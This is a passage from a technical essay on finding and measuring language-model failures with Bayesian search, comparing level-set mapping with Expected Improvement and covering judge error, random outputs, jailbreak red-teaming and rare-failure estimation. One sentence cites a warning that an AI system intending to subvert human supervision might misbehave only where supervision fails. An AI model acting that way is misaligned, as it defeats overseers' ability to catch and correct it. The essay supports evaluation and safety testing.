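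Huang and colleagues conclude that their failure rates are a lower bound. The sample of 80 questions suggests a modest undercount, with five missed failures and one false failure, but it is too small to establish a bound. It also mixed guided with unguided questions and failures with successes. A random sample of the guided failures would have tested the claims in the table more directly.

Such a check might have turned up faulty questions. The paper prints five guided maths questions that the target failed, and at least two have no valid answer. One gives two facts about Peter and Quinton, but the first makes Quinton 25½ years old and the second makes him 13⅓. Another describes 15 trivia answers with three times as many right as wrong, which is impossible in whole numbers. Since the expected answer was a number, a target that pointed out the contradiction would also have counted as failing.

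These questions may still expose a weakness. They are like the homework helper's impossible premises, and a model that answers them with a number has made a mistake. But that mistake is not the failure of multi-step reasoning that Huang and colleagues describe, and a developer who trained the model on the reference answers would make the weakness worse.

Faulty reference answers probably don't explain most of the failures, because failure rates fell when weaker models wrote the questions. With the bandit and adjusted embeddings on StrategyQA, the rate was 43.2% with GPT-5 as the generator and 24.6% with Gemma 3 27B. If faulty reference answers were the main cause, the weaker generator should have produced more apparent failures, unless its questions were also much easier.

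### A search can find failures and still map them badly

As with Bayesian red teaming, we can use the random failure rate to estimate roughly what share of the existing failures the search found. Huang and colleagues' StrategyQA set has 1,603 questions, so a random failure rate of 17.3% implies about 280 failures. If the search drew from the whole set, superlevel-set sampling found about a sixth of them. The GSM8K set has 1,319 questions and a random failure rate of 7.0%, which implies about 90 failures. On the same assumption, the search found about a third of them.

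The search could also have classified the untested questions, because the Gaussian process predicts a score for each one. Huang and colleagues had the target's scores for these collections and could have counted the classification errors, but they don't report the number.

An experiment from October 2026 shows why the count matters. Gibson, Tomlin and Sastry (2026), in *ATLAS-AL*, developed a level-set search that divides its tests between the estimated boundary and the interior of the region. They also ran it with boundary tests only and with interior tests only. The targets were three standard test functions with 100 inputs each, and the region to be found filled 5% of the space. Each search had 538 tests, plus 112 for correcting the Gaussian process's predictions. The F1 scores below measure the map on a million check points:

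| Where the search tested | Ackley: tests inside the region | F1 | Rastrigin: tests inside the region | F1 | Rosenbrock: tests inside the region | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary only | 48% | 0.22 | 1.5% | 0.26 | 22% | 0.50 |
| Interior only | 86% | 0.31 | 91% | 0.01 | 91% | 0.02 |
| Half and half | 52% | 0.31 | 50% | 0.27 | 48% | 0.46 |

On the Rastrigin function, 91% of the interior tests landed in the region, but the resulting map identified fewer than 1% of the region's points. The boundary search rarely hit the region but produced a far better map. On the Ackley function, interior tests didn't make the map worse. ProEval's rule also favours the interior, so its high failure rates are compatible with either outcome. We can't tell from this experiment which is more likely, because smooth functions of 100 numbers are very different from language.

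### The comparison with Expected Improvement is still missing

Huang and colleagues' baselines for failure discovery are random choice, unguided generation and randomly guided generation. Their appendices compare ways of selecting source models and embedding questions, but include no other acquisition function. They mention Bayesian red teaming in their review of earlier work but don't include it in their experiments.

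The experiments therefore can't separate the benefit of the level-set objective from the benefit of a good Gaussian process. Random choice doesn't use the prior, the embeddings or earlier results. A search that tested the question with the highest predicted failure score would use all three, and might have found just as many failures.

EI might have done well too, because the scores were pass or fail. It can still rank questions sensibly after the first failure raises the incumbent to 1. In the earlier example, it ranked a likely failure (mean 0.9, standard deviation 0.1) above an unexplored question (mean 0.2, standard deviation 0.4). A question with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.4 would rank above both, with an EI of 0.033. Superlevel-set sampling with t = 0.5 and β = 0 ranks the three in the same order. The two rules are more likely to disagree when the judge gives graded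 scores, as with A and B.

Later papers from 2026 come close to the missing experiment without running it:

- Gibson and colleagues also attacked image classifiers and included an existing method based on Bayesian optimisation. It reached its first success after an average of 36 to 102 queries, while their own search took 83 to 229. But it stops at its first success, so there was no set of failures to compare.
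- Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Where World Models Break*, looked for inputs that cause large errors in world models, which predict what will follow an action. With 64 tests on a grid of 12,016 inputs, 11% of random searches reached the chosen error threshold, compared with 41% of searches using the upper confidence bound and 55% using their own method. The search returns a shortlist instead of a map, and neither EI nor a level-set rule took part.
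- *BOReFT* (2026) compares EI with two other acquisition functions in a search that uses a language model. In a version of the word-guessing game Semantle, a logarithmic form of EI found 8 of 15 held-out targets, the upper confidence bound found 6, and Thompson sampling, which chooses according to random draws from the predictions, found 3. Each search had one hidden target, which is the kind of task EI suits.

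As of early December 2026, no published test seems to have compared EI with a level-set rule on a language model's failures, using the same Gaussian process and budget for both. Such a test would need a pool whose scores are all known, and it would have to measure the errors in each method's map as well as the failures found.

Shi and colleagues also have a check for when nobody knows all the scores. After the search ended, they tested the immediate neighbours of the worst inputs with fresh random seeds. These neighbours had an average error of 1.25, against at most 0.61 around the control inputs, so the failures extended beyond the points the search had picked. A red team could do the same by changing the names and numbers in a generated question, which would show whether it had found part of a failure region or a single odd question.

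### From wrong answers to unsafe ones

ProEval's discovery experiments searched only for errors in reasoning, not for prompts that make a model behave unsafely. Huang and colleagues also used four safety datasets, but only to estimate average scores. In those experiments the models rated content, and a failure meant disagreeing with people about whether it was harmful.

The search method would carry over, since it needs only scores and a measure of similarity, but the size of the benefit may differ. The target failed on 7% to 17% of randomly chosen pool questions, which gave the Gaussian process plenty of failures to learn from. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) concerns safety failures that have become exceedingly rare after training. With failures that rare, the first few hundred tests will probably find none, and the search will depend entirely on its prior.

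That prior may also be weaker for safety. Most models find the same sums hard, but whether a model misbehaves depends heavily on how its developer trained it. In the UK AISI study, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 misbehaved in only a few scenarios, which would have been a poor guide to Gemini 2.5 Pro, because it misbehaved in every scenario. The prior should be more useful to a developer testing successive versions of its own model, because those versions probably share more weaknesses.

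## What makes a failure region hard to measure in a language model?

Results from earlier models can show where to start a search, but mapping the failures is still difficult. One reason is that the target model answers partly at random and may behave differently after a one-word edit. The red team's choices, such as how to weight inputs and where to set the threshold, add to the difficulty. Several of these obstacles also weaken Expected Improvement (EI), even though it is used to find only the worst failure.

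### One region, three extents

Suppose the homework helper's only remaining failure is that it invents answers to age riddles such as the captain problem. These riddles make up 1% of pupils' questions, so the failure region has an extent of 1% in ordinary use. A tester who writes equal numbers of five kinds of problem, including age riddles, will measure 20%. If pranksters send riddles 80% of the time, the extent for them is 80%, even though the model and the region are the same in all three cases.

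A red team that knows how it chose its tests can convert one figure into another. If it drew n tests from a weighting g, its estimate under a different weighting p is

extent under p ≈ (1/n) Σ 1{f(xᵢ) ≥ t} · p(xᵢ)/g(xᵢ)

In 1,000 tests from the five-part grid, about 200 are riddles, and all of them fail. Under the pupils' weighting, each counts as 0.01/0.20 = 0.05 of a failure, so the estimated failure rate is 200 × 0.05/1,000 = 1%. Reweighting from the pupils' questions to the pranksters' is less reliable. A sample of 1,000 pupils' questions contains about ten riddles, and each now counts 80 times, so one riddle more or fewer moves the estimate by eight percentage points. Reweighting also can't account for a kind of question that the tests left out.

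The weighting also determines which part of a region causes most of the failures. *AL-SPCE* (2025), a study of simulations with random outputs, multiplies each input's chance of failure by its probability under the weighting. In one example, a structure fails when the load on it exceeds its strength. Cases where load and strength are about equal contribute most to the overall chance of failure, because cases where load far exceeds strength are rare.

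Attackers have no fixed weighting over prompts, since they send more of whatever works. The best a red team can do is keep its map of failures separate from any weighting and report the failure region's extent under several named weightings. Expected Improvement (EI) avoids this problem because its formula doesn't include the weighting, p.

### Connected in one representation, scattered in another

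Before the repairs, the homework helper also failed on cluttered problems. Suppose we test it on three problems from each of four topics, with zero, two and four irrelevant sentences added, and it fails only on the problems with four. If we order all twelve problems by number of irrelevant sentences, the four failures sit together at one end. An embedding based on meaning might instead order them by topic, and then every third problem fails and the failures form four separate pieces.

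With equal weights, the extent is one third in both cases, but the number of tests needed to find the failures is very different. When the failures are all at one end, a search that keeps testing the middle of the remaining range finds the boundary in at most four tests. When every third problem fails, a problem's neighbours are a poor guide to its result, and a search that relies on them might have to test all twelve.

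A claim that a model has four failure regions therefore means little without the representation used to identify them. As with the grid in *Manifold of Failure*, the regions do not necessarily have separate causes.

A red team can check a representation before relying on it by setting aside some of the prompts it has tested, predicting their scores from the others, and comparing the errors with those from always guessing the average score. If the predictions are no better, closeness in that representation doesn't help predict failure. A poor representation harms EI just as much, because EI uses the same predictions. It doesn't affect an estimate of the region's extent from a random sample, because that estimate doesn't use distances between prompts.

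### More dimensions, more boundary

Suppose each test covers a fifth of the range of every factor. Covering the whole space then takes 5 × 5 = 25 tests with two factors, 15,625 with six, and nearly 10 million with ten. Testing only along the failure region's boundary doesn't help much, because the boundary can have just one dimension fewer than the space. Extra dimensions slow both optimisation and mapping, but mapping requires more information. An optimiser often searches for a single point, as Letham and colleagues point out. It can also abandon areas that look unpromising, whereas a map must be accurate there too.

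The straddle rule also stops being useful when inputs have many dimensions. Almost every untested input is then far from all the tested ones, so the standard deviation is high nearly everywhere and most inputs get similar scores. Ngo and colleagues found that in this setting the rule behaved much like random sampling on many of their problems.

Their method, trust-region level set estimation (TRLSE), concentrates on a number of small boxes, called trust regions, and moves them towards the boundary. It repeats these steps:

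1. Move each box's centre to the point inside it with a predicted score closest to the threshold.
2. Enlarge the box if the range of plausible scores inside it is centred on the threshold, and shrink it if the range lies mostly to one side.
3. Discard any box that has shrunk below half its starting volume, and open a new one at the point outside the boxes with the highest straddle score.
4. Test the point inside the boxes with the highest straddle score, using a separate Gaussian process for each box.

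With a threshold of 0.5, a box with plausible scores from 0.2 to 0.8 grows by a factor of 1.76. A box with plausible scores from 0.5 to 0.9 shrinks to 28% of its volume and is discarded if it was still at its starting size.

The boxes guide the testing but cover very little of the map. Ngo and colleagues recommend that each box start about half as wide as the space in every dimension. In 100 dimensions, such a box fills less than 10⁻³⁰ of the volume. A single Gaussian process fitted to all the tests classifies everything outside the boxes, and the method's accuracy guarantee covers only this outside area.

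Ngo and colleagues compared TRLSE with random sampling, the straddle rule and a neural-network method on eight problems with 10 to 1,000 inputs. TRLSE's final F1 score was significantly better than all three on five of the eight. These are its scores on three problems, next to the score for simply labelling every point as above the threshold:

| Problem | Inputs | Share of space above threshold | TRLSE | Labelling everything as above |
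|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car side impact | 74 | 24% | 0.87 | 0.39 |
| Ackley function | 200 | 20% | 0.84 | 0.33 |
| Rosenbrock function | 1,000 | 20% | 0.42 | 0.33 |

So a level-set search can work with 200 input variables, at least on a smooth test function. With 1,000, TRLSE beat the other methods but did only slightly better than the trivial map. The plain straddle rule did best on a vehicle-design problem with 124 variables, where only 3.3% of the space was above the threshold. This should worry red teams, because well-trained models also fail on a small share of inputs.

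Ngo and colleagues scored the maps on points drawn evenly from the whole space. In a text embedding, most such points don't correspond to any sentence a person would write, so a red team should check its map on real prompts. It can also replace the embedding with a few well-chosen factors. If it needs only the region's extent, it can sample at random, because the number of tests required, which Bect and colleagues give as 1/(δ²α), doesn't depend on the dimension. Measuring an extent (α) of 17% with a relative error (δ) of 10% takes about 590 tests.

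### Jumps between neighbouring prompts

Suppose one extra word raises the homework helper's score from 0.1 to 0.9. With a threshold of 0.5, the failure region has a clear edge, yet no input scores exactly 0.5. A Gaussian process with a smooth kernel fits a slope across the jump and predicts intermediate scores that never occur, so it may misplace the edge. A kernel with a shorter range would give a sharper edge, but it would also treat similar prompts as nearly unrelated everywhere else.

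In *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models*, Betti, Chatzi and Tiso (2026) avoid the problem by recording only whether each result reached the threshold, instead of predicting the score. They then fit a support vector machine, a classifier that places the dividing surface as far as possible from the nearest examples on each side. To choose the next tests, they simulate a particle moving along this surface and pick a well-spaced batch of points from its path.

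They compared this with the straddle rule on three simulated systems. In one, a ball rolled over ground with two hollows, and the task was to predict which hollow it would stop in. The straddle rule did well at first, but only the classifiers reached an F1 score of 0.97 within 250 simulations. On a model of a genetic switch with four inputs, the Gaussian process methods did not reach 0.95 in any repeat of the experiment. They also did poorly on a simulated dam break.

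The method has limits that matter for language models. It assumes that the same input always gives the same result. It refines a piece of boundary that the first tests found, but Betti and colleagues see no obvious reason it would discover a separate piece. On their most sharply curved test boundary, random sampling made the best maps early on. A red team that suspects jumps should therefore spread its first tests widely before it switches to a classifier. The method also loses information about severity, because a classifier treats scores of 0.6 and 0.9 alike.

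Jumps probably harm EI less. It uses the same blurred predictions, but it only has to find a point on the high side of a jump, not locate the edge. EI will work poorly if the high side is a very small region, since tests nearby give no sign that the region exists.

### Prompts that fail only sometimes

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a prompt may fail on, say, 30% of runs. The failure score f(x) therefore has to be the probability that x fails on a single run, and the threshold t has to be a probability too. A prompt that fails on 30% of runs is inside the failure region if t = 0.1 but outside it if t = 0.5. One way to choose t is to base it on how many attempts a user will make. Over ten attempts, a prompt that fails on 6.7% of runs has about a 50% chance of failing at least once.

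Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran 876 harmful requests 20 times each on four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. A judge labelled every answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18–28% of requests did not get the same label every time. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single run matched the majority label 92.5% of the time, three runs 95.1% and ten runs 97.8%.

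These figures overstate how well single tests work for mapping. Most requests were far from the boundary, as 83% of that model's answers were refusals. The majority label also counts a request as a refusal even if the model fully complies in 6 of 20 runs and refuses in the rest. The instability was concentrated in borderline topics. By Larsen's measure, 89% of copyright requests were unstable, compared with none of the self-harm requests. A boundary search deliberately tests borderline prompts, so it will need the most repeats.

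Showing with 95% confidence that a prompt's failure chance is below a 50% threshold takes about 20 runs if the true chance is 30%, and about 380 if it is 45%. Each repeated run could have tested a new prompt instead.

For the average failure rate, new prompts are always the better choice. If a red team divides N runs among randomly chosen prompts, with r runs each, the variance of its estimate is

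(rV + W)/N

where V is the variance of f(x) between prompts and W is the average variance between runs of the same prompt. Raising r can only increase this or leave it unchanged. However, one run per prompt can't distinguish a model that fails on every prompt 30% of the time from one that always fails on 30% of prompts. At t = 0.5, the extent is zero for one and 30% for the other.

*Active Learning for Data-Efficient Calibration of Stochastic Simulation Models* (2026) gives a rule for when to repeat a test. The rule compares several plans for the next few tests. Each plan tries one new input and otherwise repeats old ones, but at a different point in the sequence. The search tests a new input now only if the best plan starts with one. Planning further ahead makes repetition more likely.

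A Gaussian process can reduce the need for repeats by pooling verdicts on similar prompts. Because a chance has to stay between 0 and 1, Letham and colleagues write it as f(x) = Φ(h(x)) and apply the Gaussian process to h, which has no limits. If h(x) has mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

P(f(x) ≥ t) = Φ((μ − Φ⁻¹(t))/σ)

For example, a prompt with μ = −0.56 and σ = 0.4 has a 30% chance of failing on its next run. Its chance of belonging to the failure region is 8% at t = 0.5 and 96% at t = 0.1.

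Yes-or-no results make it harder to calculate in advance how a test would change the predictions, because the updated predictions are no longer normally distributed. Letham and colleagues derived an exact formula for how a pass or a failure on one input would change every other input's chance of being in the failure region, so stepwise uncertainty reduction (SUR) can still be used. The formula also led them to a new rule, expected absolute volume change, which selects the test expected to change the estimated size of the region most.

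Letham and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing tests on problems with two, six and eight inputs, and ran each search 280 times. The straddle rule was among the best with two inputs but did worse than evenly spread tests with eight. The volume rule and another rule based on the whole map did best on the larger problems. One rule based only on uncertainty at the tested input placed 99% of its tests near the edge of the six-input space, compared with 47% for even spreading. They conclude that every comparison of level-set methods should include random or evenly spread tests.

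Random outputs weaken EI as well, since one unlucky run can set a misleading incumbent.

### When the judge is wrong

Repeating a test averages out chance, but it doesn't correct a judge that keeps making the same mistake. Suppose the homework helper's judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of good answers. For the age riddles, this gives:

| Weighting | True extent | Share of answers flagged | Share of flagged answers that are real failures |
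|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils | 1% | 5.9% | 15% |
| Five-part grid | 20% | 22% | 82% |
| Pranksters | 80% | 73% | 99% |

The same judge overstates the extent nearly sixfold for pupils and understates it for pranksters. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a standard correction:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

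Sensitivity is the share of failures that the judge catches (0.90 here), and specificity is the share of good answers that it passes (0.95). For the pupils, the formula gives (0.0585 − 0.05)/0.85 = 1%, which is the correct rate.

People have to label some answers to measure sensitivity and specificity. In one example from the paper, with a fairly inaccurate judge, about 200 human labels were needed to get a confidence interval narrower than ten percentage points, even with unlimited automatic verdicts. That precision may be good enough for an extent of 20%, but not for one of 1%. The correction also helps little when a judge misses most failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that caught about a fifth of the failures in conversations with transaction agents. With that judge, a reported failure rate of 10% could mean a true rate of 29–56%, and a reported rate of zero was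 almost uninformative.

Judges make more mistakes on some topics than others, so a single correction can fix the estimated size of a failure region but not the picture of where the failures are. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) tested six models as judges. They were generally poor at recognising unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better with explicit harm such as violence. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked judges against more than 6,000 human labels and found that accuracy varied with the attack, the target model and the topic, and was often close to chance. However, these answers were unusually hard to judge, because another automatic judge had already flagged all of them as harmful.

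Uneven errors can put a whole topic on the wrong side of the boundary. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) converts a limit on a model's true failure rate into a limit on the judged rate, and the same formula works for a single prompt:

judged threshold = false-alarm rate + (sensitivity − false-alarm rate) × t

With t = 0.1 and the judge above, the judged threshold is 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.1 = 13.5%. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 15% of good answers to problems about money. Even if the model always answers a money problem well, its judged failure rate will be about 15%, which is above the threshold. The map will then show the whole topic as a failure region, and more repeats will only make this look more certain. Correcting this requires measuring the judge's errors separately in each part of the map, using human labels from each part.

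Human checks cost more, so a search has to ration them. *Active learning for level set estimation under cost-dependent input uncertainty* (Inatsu, Karasuyama and colleagues, 2019) describes a search that chooses the pair of input and measuring instrument that should classify the most additional inputs per unit of cost. This could help a red team decide when a noisy judge is good enough. But the method assumes that errors average out to zero, so it would not detect a judge that is biased on one topic.

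Judge error may harm EI even more than it harms mapping. A search for the highest score tends to collect answers that the judge overrates, and a single false score of 1.0 is enough to become the incumbent. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that such mistakes made many attacks look more successful than they were.

### Where to set the threshold

Raising the threshold on graded scores can only shrink the failure region, but it can increase or decrease the number of pieces. Suppose the homework helper, before its repairs, gets some problems that are both slightly cluttered and slightly inconsistent, and that these score about 0.4. At a threshold of 0.35, they link the cluttered problems to the impossible ones, so the region is a single piece. At 0.5 they drop out, leaving two pieces. At 0.8 only the impossible problems remain, so there is one piece again.

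A small change in the threshold can also greatly change how much counts as failure, as it did on GPT-5-Mini's map in *Manifold of Failure*. Larsen's results similarly depended on whether partial answers counted as unsafe. When they did, 17.8% of requests switched between safe and unsafe across runs, compared with 11.4% when partial answers counted as safe.

A red team can map the failure region at any threshold t using one Gaussian process fitted to graded scores. The team can plot the region's extent against t and look for flat stretches, where the exact choice of t makes little difference. With the typical scores in the original example, the homework helper's extent is 17% for thresholds above 0.1 and up to 0.6, and 2% for thresholds above 0.6 and up to 0.9. Inputs that certainly score above 0.8 also score above 0.5, so some tests help map the region at both thresholds.

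Tests aimed at one boundary may leave another uncertain. A simple remedy is to calculate each input's straddle score at every threshold of interest and use the highest. With thresholds of 0.5 and 0.85, the search still tests B and C first, but Candidate A, the near-certain failure whose severity is in doubt, now scores higher, so the search may return to it. This change doesn't affect EI, which has no threshold.

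A classifier trained only on passes and failures needs a separate fit for each threshold. Betti and colleagues suggest using the boundary for one threshold as a starting point for fitting the boundary at a nearby threshold. Where every score jumps from 0.1 to 0.9, any threshold between the two gives the same boundary, so one fit is enough for all of them.

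## When is the worst case or the failure rate the better target?

A good map of the failure region takes many tests, and some purposes don't need one. A red team needs only one example to show that a model can do something terrible, and it needs only the failure rate to say how often pupils will get a wrong answer.

### The case for the worst failure

An attacker who wants usable instructions for a crime needs only one prompt that works. If one prompt in a million works, someone who tries prompts at random needs about 700,000 attempts for a 50% chance of success. But attackers adapt their prompts and share the successful ones, so a low failure rate offers little protection. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A universal jailbreak gets past a model's safeguards on many different requests. More generally,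 Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that rare inputs can become much more common when the mix of inputs changes, especially if an adversary chooses the change.

A tiny region can also contain the most serious failure. Suppose one question in a million makes the homework helper reveal another pupil's records, and the school considers one leak as bad as a million wrong answers. Leaks then do nearly six times as much harm overall as wrong answers to 17% of questions. Yet they would barely show on a map weighted by how often pupils ask each question. EI isn't weighted by frequency, so it would favour questions likely to cause a leak if the judge scores leaks above wrong answers.

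A single counterexample also refutes a claim that a model never does something, but no number of passed tests can prove it. After n random tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. So 3,000 passes support only the claim that the model fails less than about once in a thousand tests.

These arguments don't all support EI. An attacker needs a prompt that is bad enough, which may be far from the worst, and a counterexample only has to reach the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the incumbent is 0.30 and two prompts are untested. The first has a predicted mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and the second has a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.40. EI is higher for the first prompt, at 0.15 against 0.11, because that prompt is almost certain to beat 0.30. But the second has a 23% chance of reaching the threshold,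 against 16% for the first. If any failure is enough, a team should test the prompt with the highest chance of reaching the threshold.

### What one failure leaves open

The attacker's need for only one input is also a reason to map the region, because the developer has to block all of it. If 1,000 prompts produce dangerous instructions and the developer blocks the worst one, an attacker can use any of the other 999.

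A single failure gives the developer little guidance on how to fix the model. The homework helper's answer to the captain problem could come from failing to detect missing information, from confusion about ages, or from the wording of one old riddle. Each cause calls for different training examples. To tell them apart, the developer has to change one feature of the problem at a time, for example by asking for the captain's height or by stating his or her age.

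One example also cannot show whether a repair worked. If the retrained helper declines to guess the captain's age, it may have learned to recognise unanswerable questions or just the answer to that riddle. Thirty new riddles of the same kind would be a better test. If the helper passes them all, its failure rate on such riddles is probably below 10%. But the developer needs at least a rough map of the failure region to know which riddles count as the same kind.

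### When the rate matters most

The failure rate matters most when a decision depends on the total number of failures, or on whether one version of a model fails less often than another. A service that answers 10 million questions a day and fails on one in a million will fail about ten times a day. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, note that large-scale use can make unlikely events certain to happen eventually.

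A failure rate is easier to estimate than a map of where failures occur, because errors in the map can cancel. A map that wrongly flags 1% of pupils' questions and misses another 1% still gives the right rate. However, the rate depends on how the inputs are weighted.

The worst score is often useless for comparing models. If two releases of the homework helper each have a failure that scores 1.0, the worst score can't distinguish them. Suppose their failure rates are 17% and 15%. With a separate random sample for each release, it takes about 2,600 questions per release to reduce the margin of error on the difference to two percentage points. If both releases answer the same questions and their results differ on 4% of them, about 380 questions are enough.

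A failure rate doesn't show developers what went wrong. In *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling*, Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues at Waymo make this objection to methods that only estimate how often a self-driving car gets into trouble. They also want concrete examples, preferably of failures that are both likely on the road and new to the engineers.

### Estimating an average with few tests

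When each test is expensive, Bayesian quadrature can estimate an average from fewer of them than random sampling needs. It fits a Gaussian process to the results and uses it to estimate

S = ∫ f(x) p(x) dx

This is the average failure score under the weighting p. If every score is 0 or 1, it is also the failure rate. For a pool of M inputs drawn from p, the estimate is the average of the predicted means μ(x), and its variance is the average covariance over all pairs of inputs in the pool. The search tests the input that will reduce this variance the most. The reduction from testing x is

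(average covariance between x and the pool)² / (σ²(x) + s²)

where s² is the noise variance of a test.

The reduction is 1.86/M² for Candidate B with its nine neighbours from the earlier example, 0.21/M² for A with nine neighbours as closely correlated with it as B's are with B, and 0.01/M² for C alone. Bayesian quadrature therefore ranks A far ahead of C, whereas the SUR rules, which target the map, gave A almost no value. We already know that A will fail, but how badly A and its neighbours fail still affects the average.

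With fixed kernel settings, the choice of tests doesn't depend on the scores. A team can therefore choose a whole batch in advance, as Huang and colleagues point out, but the search doesn't move towards failures when it finds them.

Huang and colleagues used Bayesian quadrature in ProEval, alongside the failure search in the earlier section. They estimated Gemini 2.5 Flash's error rate on nine collections of questions, with enough tests for 1% of each collection. These are the errors averaged over the nine:

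| Method | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Random sampling | 6.7 |
| Prior from other models' scores, tests chosen at random | 2.7 |
| Prior from other models' scores, tests chosen to reduce variance | 1.5 |
| Unadjusted text embeddings, tests chosen to reduce variance | 10.6 |

Most of the improvement came from the prior, and choosing the tests well added less. With unadjusted embeddings, the method did worse on average than random sampling. When no model had yet answered the questions, it beat random sampling on six of the nine collections, but its average error was 7.1 points and one estimate was off by 26.

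Huang and colleagues also report that ProEval needed 8 to 65 times fewer tests than other methods to get within one percentage point of the true rate. Sometimes it needed only one or two tests, which can't reveal much about a model, so the estimate must have been nearly right before testing began. Relying on such an estimate is useful for routine checks but risky for a model that might have a new weakness.

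### Failures too rare to sample

A failure may be too rare to appear in a test of ordinary size. AISI's research agenda *Probabilistic Methods* warns that an AI system that intends to subvert human supervision might misbehave only in the very rare cases where supervision will fail.

Wu and Hilton call the task of measuring these failures low probability estimation. Given a model M, a stated distribution of inputs and a yes-or-no property C of the output, the aim is to estimate

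P(C(M(x)) = 1)

when this probability is too small for random sampling. If it is far below 1/n, a sample of n inputs will almost always contain no failures, whether the true figure is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

They studied a small version of the problem, using language models with one, two and four layers. They counted it as a failure when the model ranked a particular word or word fragment as the most likely to come next, which happened for between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs. To find the true probabilities, they ran about 4.3 billion random inputs. They then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs of the model.

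One approach was importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the failure more common and then reweights the results. In one version, a random walk changes the input one token at a time and favours changes that bring the model closer to the target output. This works only if the walk finds failures, so it is about as hard as red-teaming.

The other approach, activation extrapolation, can estimate the failure rate without finding a failure. It starts by recording the model's internal activations just before the output. The main version splits each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts, then combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real cases into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target output. The calculation assumes that the two parts are independent, which they may not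 be.

Both approaches beat random sampling, and importance sampling was generally the more accurate of the two. But Parulekar and Liu point out that importance sampling often finds no failures for the rarest outputs and returns an estimate of zero. A team that took this zero literally would conclude that the failure can't happen.

Parulekar and Liu propose estimating the probability of the rare event in stages. Their method starts with a population of activations, keeps those closest to producing the target output, makes varied copies of them and repeats the process with a stricter cut-off. The estimated probability is the product of the shares kept at each stage, so nine stages that each keep a tenth would give an estimate of one in a billion.

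Which estimator was best depended on the cost of each kind of error. Wu and Hilton had scored estimates with the formula

r − ln r − 1, where r = true probability/estimate

Under this formula, the penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. Parulekar and Liu found that with penalties this unequal, the method that recombines activations could do best, because it tends to overestimate. With roughly equal penalties, their staged method was better on two of the three models and nearly tied on the third. A company deciding whether a model is safe to release should probably accept some overestimation, while a team dividing its time among many possible failures has more reason to want an unbiased estimate.

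All these experiments used tiny models and single-token outputs. Activation-based methods also require access to the model's internals, which outside red teams usually lack.

### Searching for several things at once

Engineers have built systems that look for failures and estimate how often they happen in the same search. Bayesian Safety Validation, the method that Moss and colleagues used on the runway detector, runs three tests per round and chooses each with a different rule. Here μ(x) is the predicted chance of failure, i is the number of the round, and c and λ are positive constants:

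- To explore, it tests the input with the highest σ(x) · p(x)^(1/(ci)).
- To refine the boundary, it tests the input with the highest [μ(x)(1 − μ(x)) + λσ(x)] · p(x)^(1/(ci)).
- To sample likely failures, it considers only inputs where h(x) = μ(x) + λσ(x) is at least 0.5, and picks one at random with probability proportional to h(x)p(x).

The exponent 1/(ci) shrinks with each round, so early tests go to inputs that are common in operation and later tests spread to less common ones.

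Moss and colleagues tested each rule alone and in combination on an artificial problem with two separate square failure regions, one of them less likely to occur in operation. Each search had 90 tests, and they averaged the results over five runs:

| Rule | Tests that failed | Error in estimated failure probability | Share of the space classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration only | 4% | 4% | 98.0% |
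| Boundary only | 41% | 94% | 96.0% |
| Likely failures only | 71% | 22% | 96.0% |
| All three | 30% | 4% | 97.8% |

The boundary rule alone did badly because it tended to refine one failure region and neglect the other. Sampling likely failures found the most failures but gave a poor estimate of their probability. Exploration alone matched the full method on the estimate and the map, so in this experiment the main benefit of combining the rules was finding seven times as many failures as exploration alone. The full method also found a more likely failure than any single rule did.

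The search tested the runway detector at different approach angles and distances to the runway. It found 571 failures in 999 tests, in several separate regions. The estimated failure probability in operation was only 0.58%, so the same number of random tests would have found about six. The 57% of the search's tests that failed is about 100 times that estimate, so it is not a measure of how often the detector fails in operation. The true failure probability is unknown, but the estimate stabilized after just over 400 tests.

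Sinha and colleagues applied a similar idea to 44,911 recorded segments of driving. A simulator replayed each segment 32 times with variations, and the score was based on how close in time the car came to a collision. They set the threshold so that 1% of segments, or about 449, counted as near-accidents.

The BAMS system chooses tests using the same measure of total uncertainty, H, as the SUR rules. It can also choose a simulation that uses less compute, with five replays instead of 32, and it compares the options by how much uncertainty each removes per unit of compute.

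After a search that used as much computation as 50 full simulations, the Gaussian process ranked all the segments by their chance of failing. The top 5% contained 80% of the near-accidents. To estimate the rate, BAMS then drew about 2,250 segments for full simulation, favouring likely failures, and reweighted the results. Reweighting keeps the estimate unbiased even if the Gaussian process is wrong. The sampled segments included 51% of the near-accidents, compared with 5% for random sampling.

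Sinha and colleagues report that random sampling had about 15 times the variance of BAMS. This probably overstates the advantage, because their baseline drew segments according to random scores, which adds noise. By the standard formula, an ordinary random sample of the same size would have about five times the variance of BAMS. That is still a large gain, but it relies on graded scores, and they warn that BAMS is less suitable for pass-or-fail results.

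They also tried the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly shifts its tests towards the worst results so far. It found only 10% of the near-accidents in the same final step, because it had concentrated its tests on some failure regions and missed the rest. Neither Waymo's experiments nor those of Moss and colleagues included EI.

### From one incident to its extent

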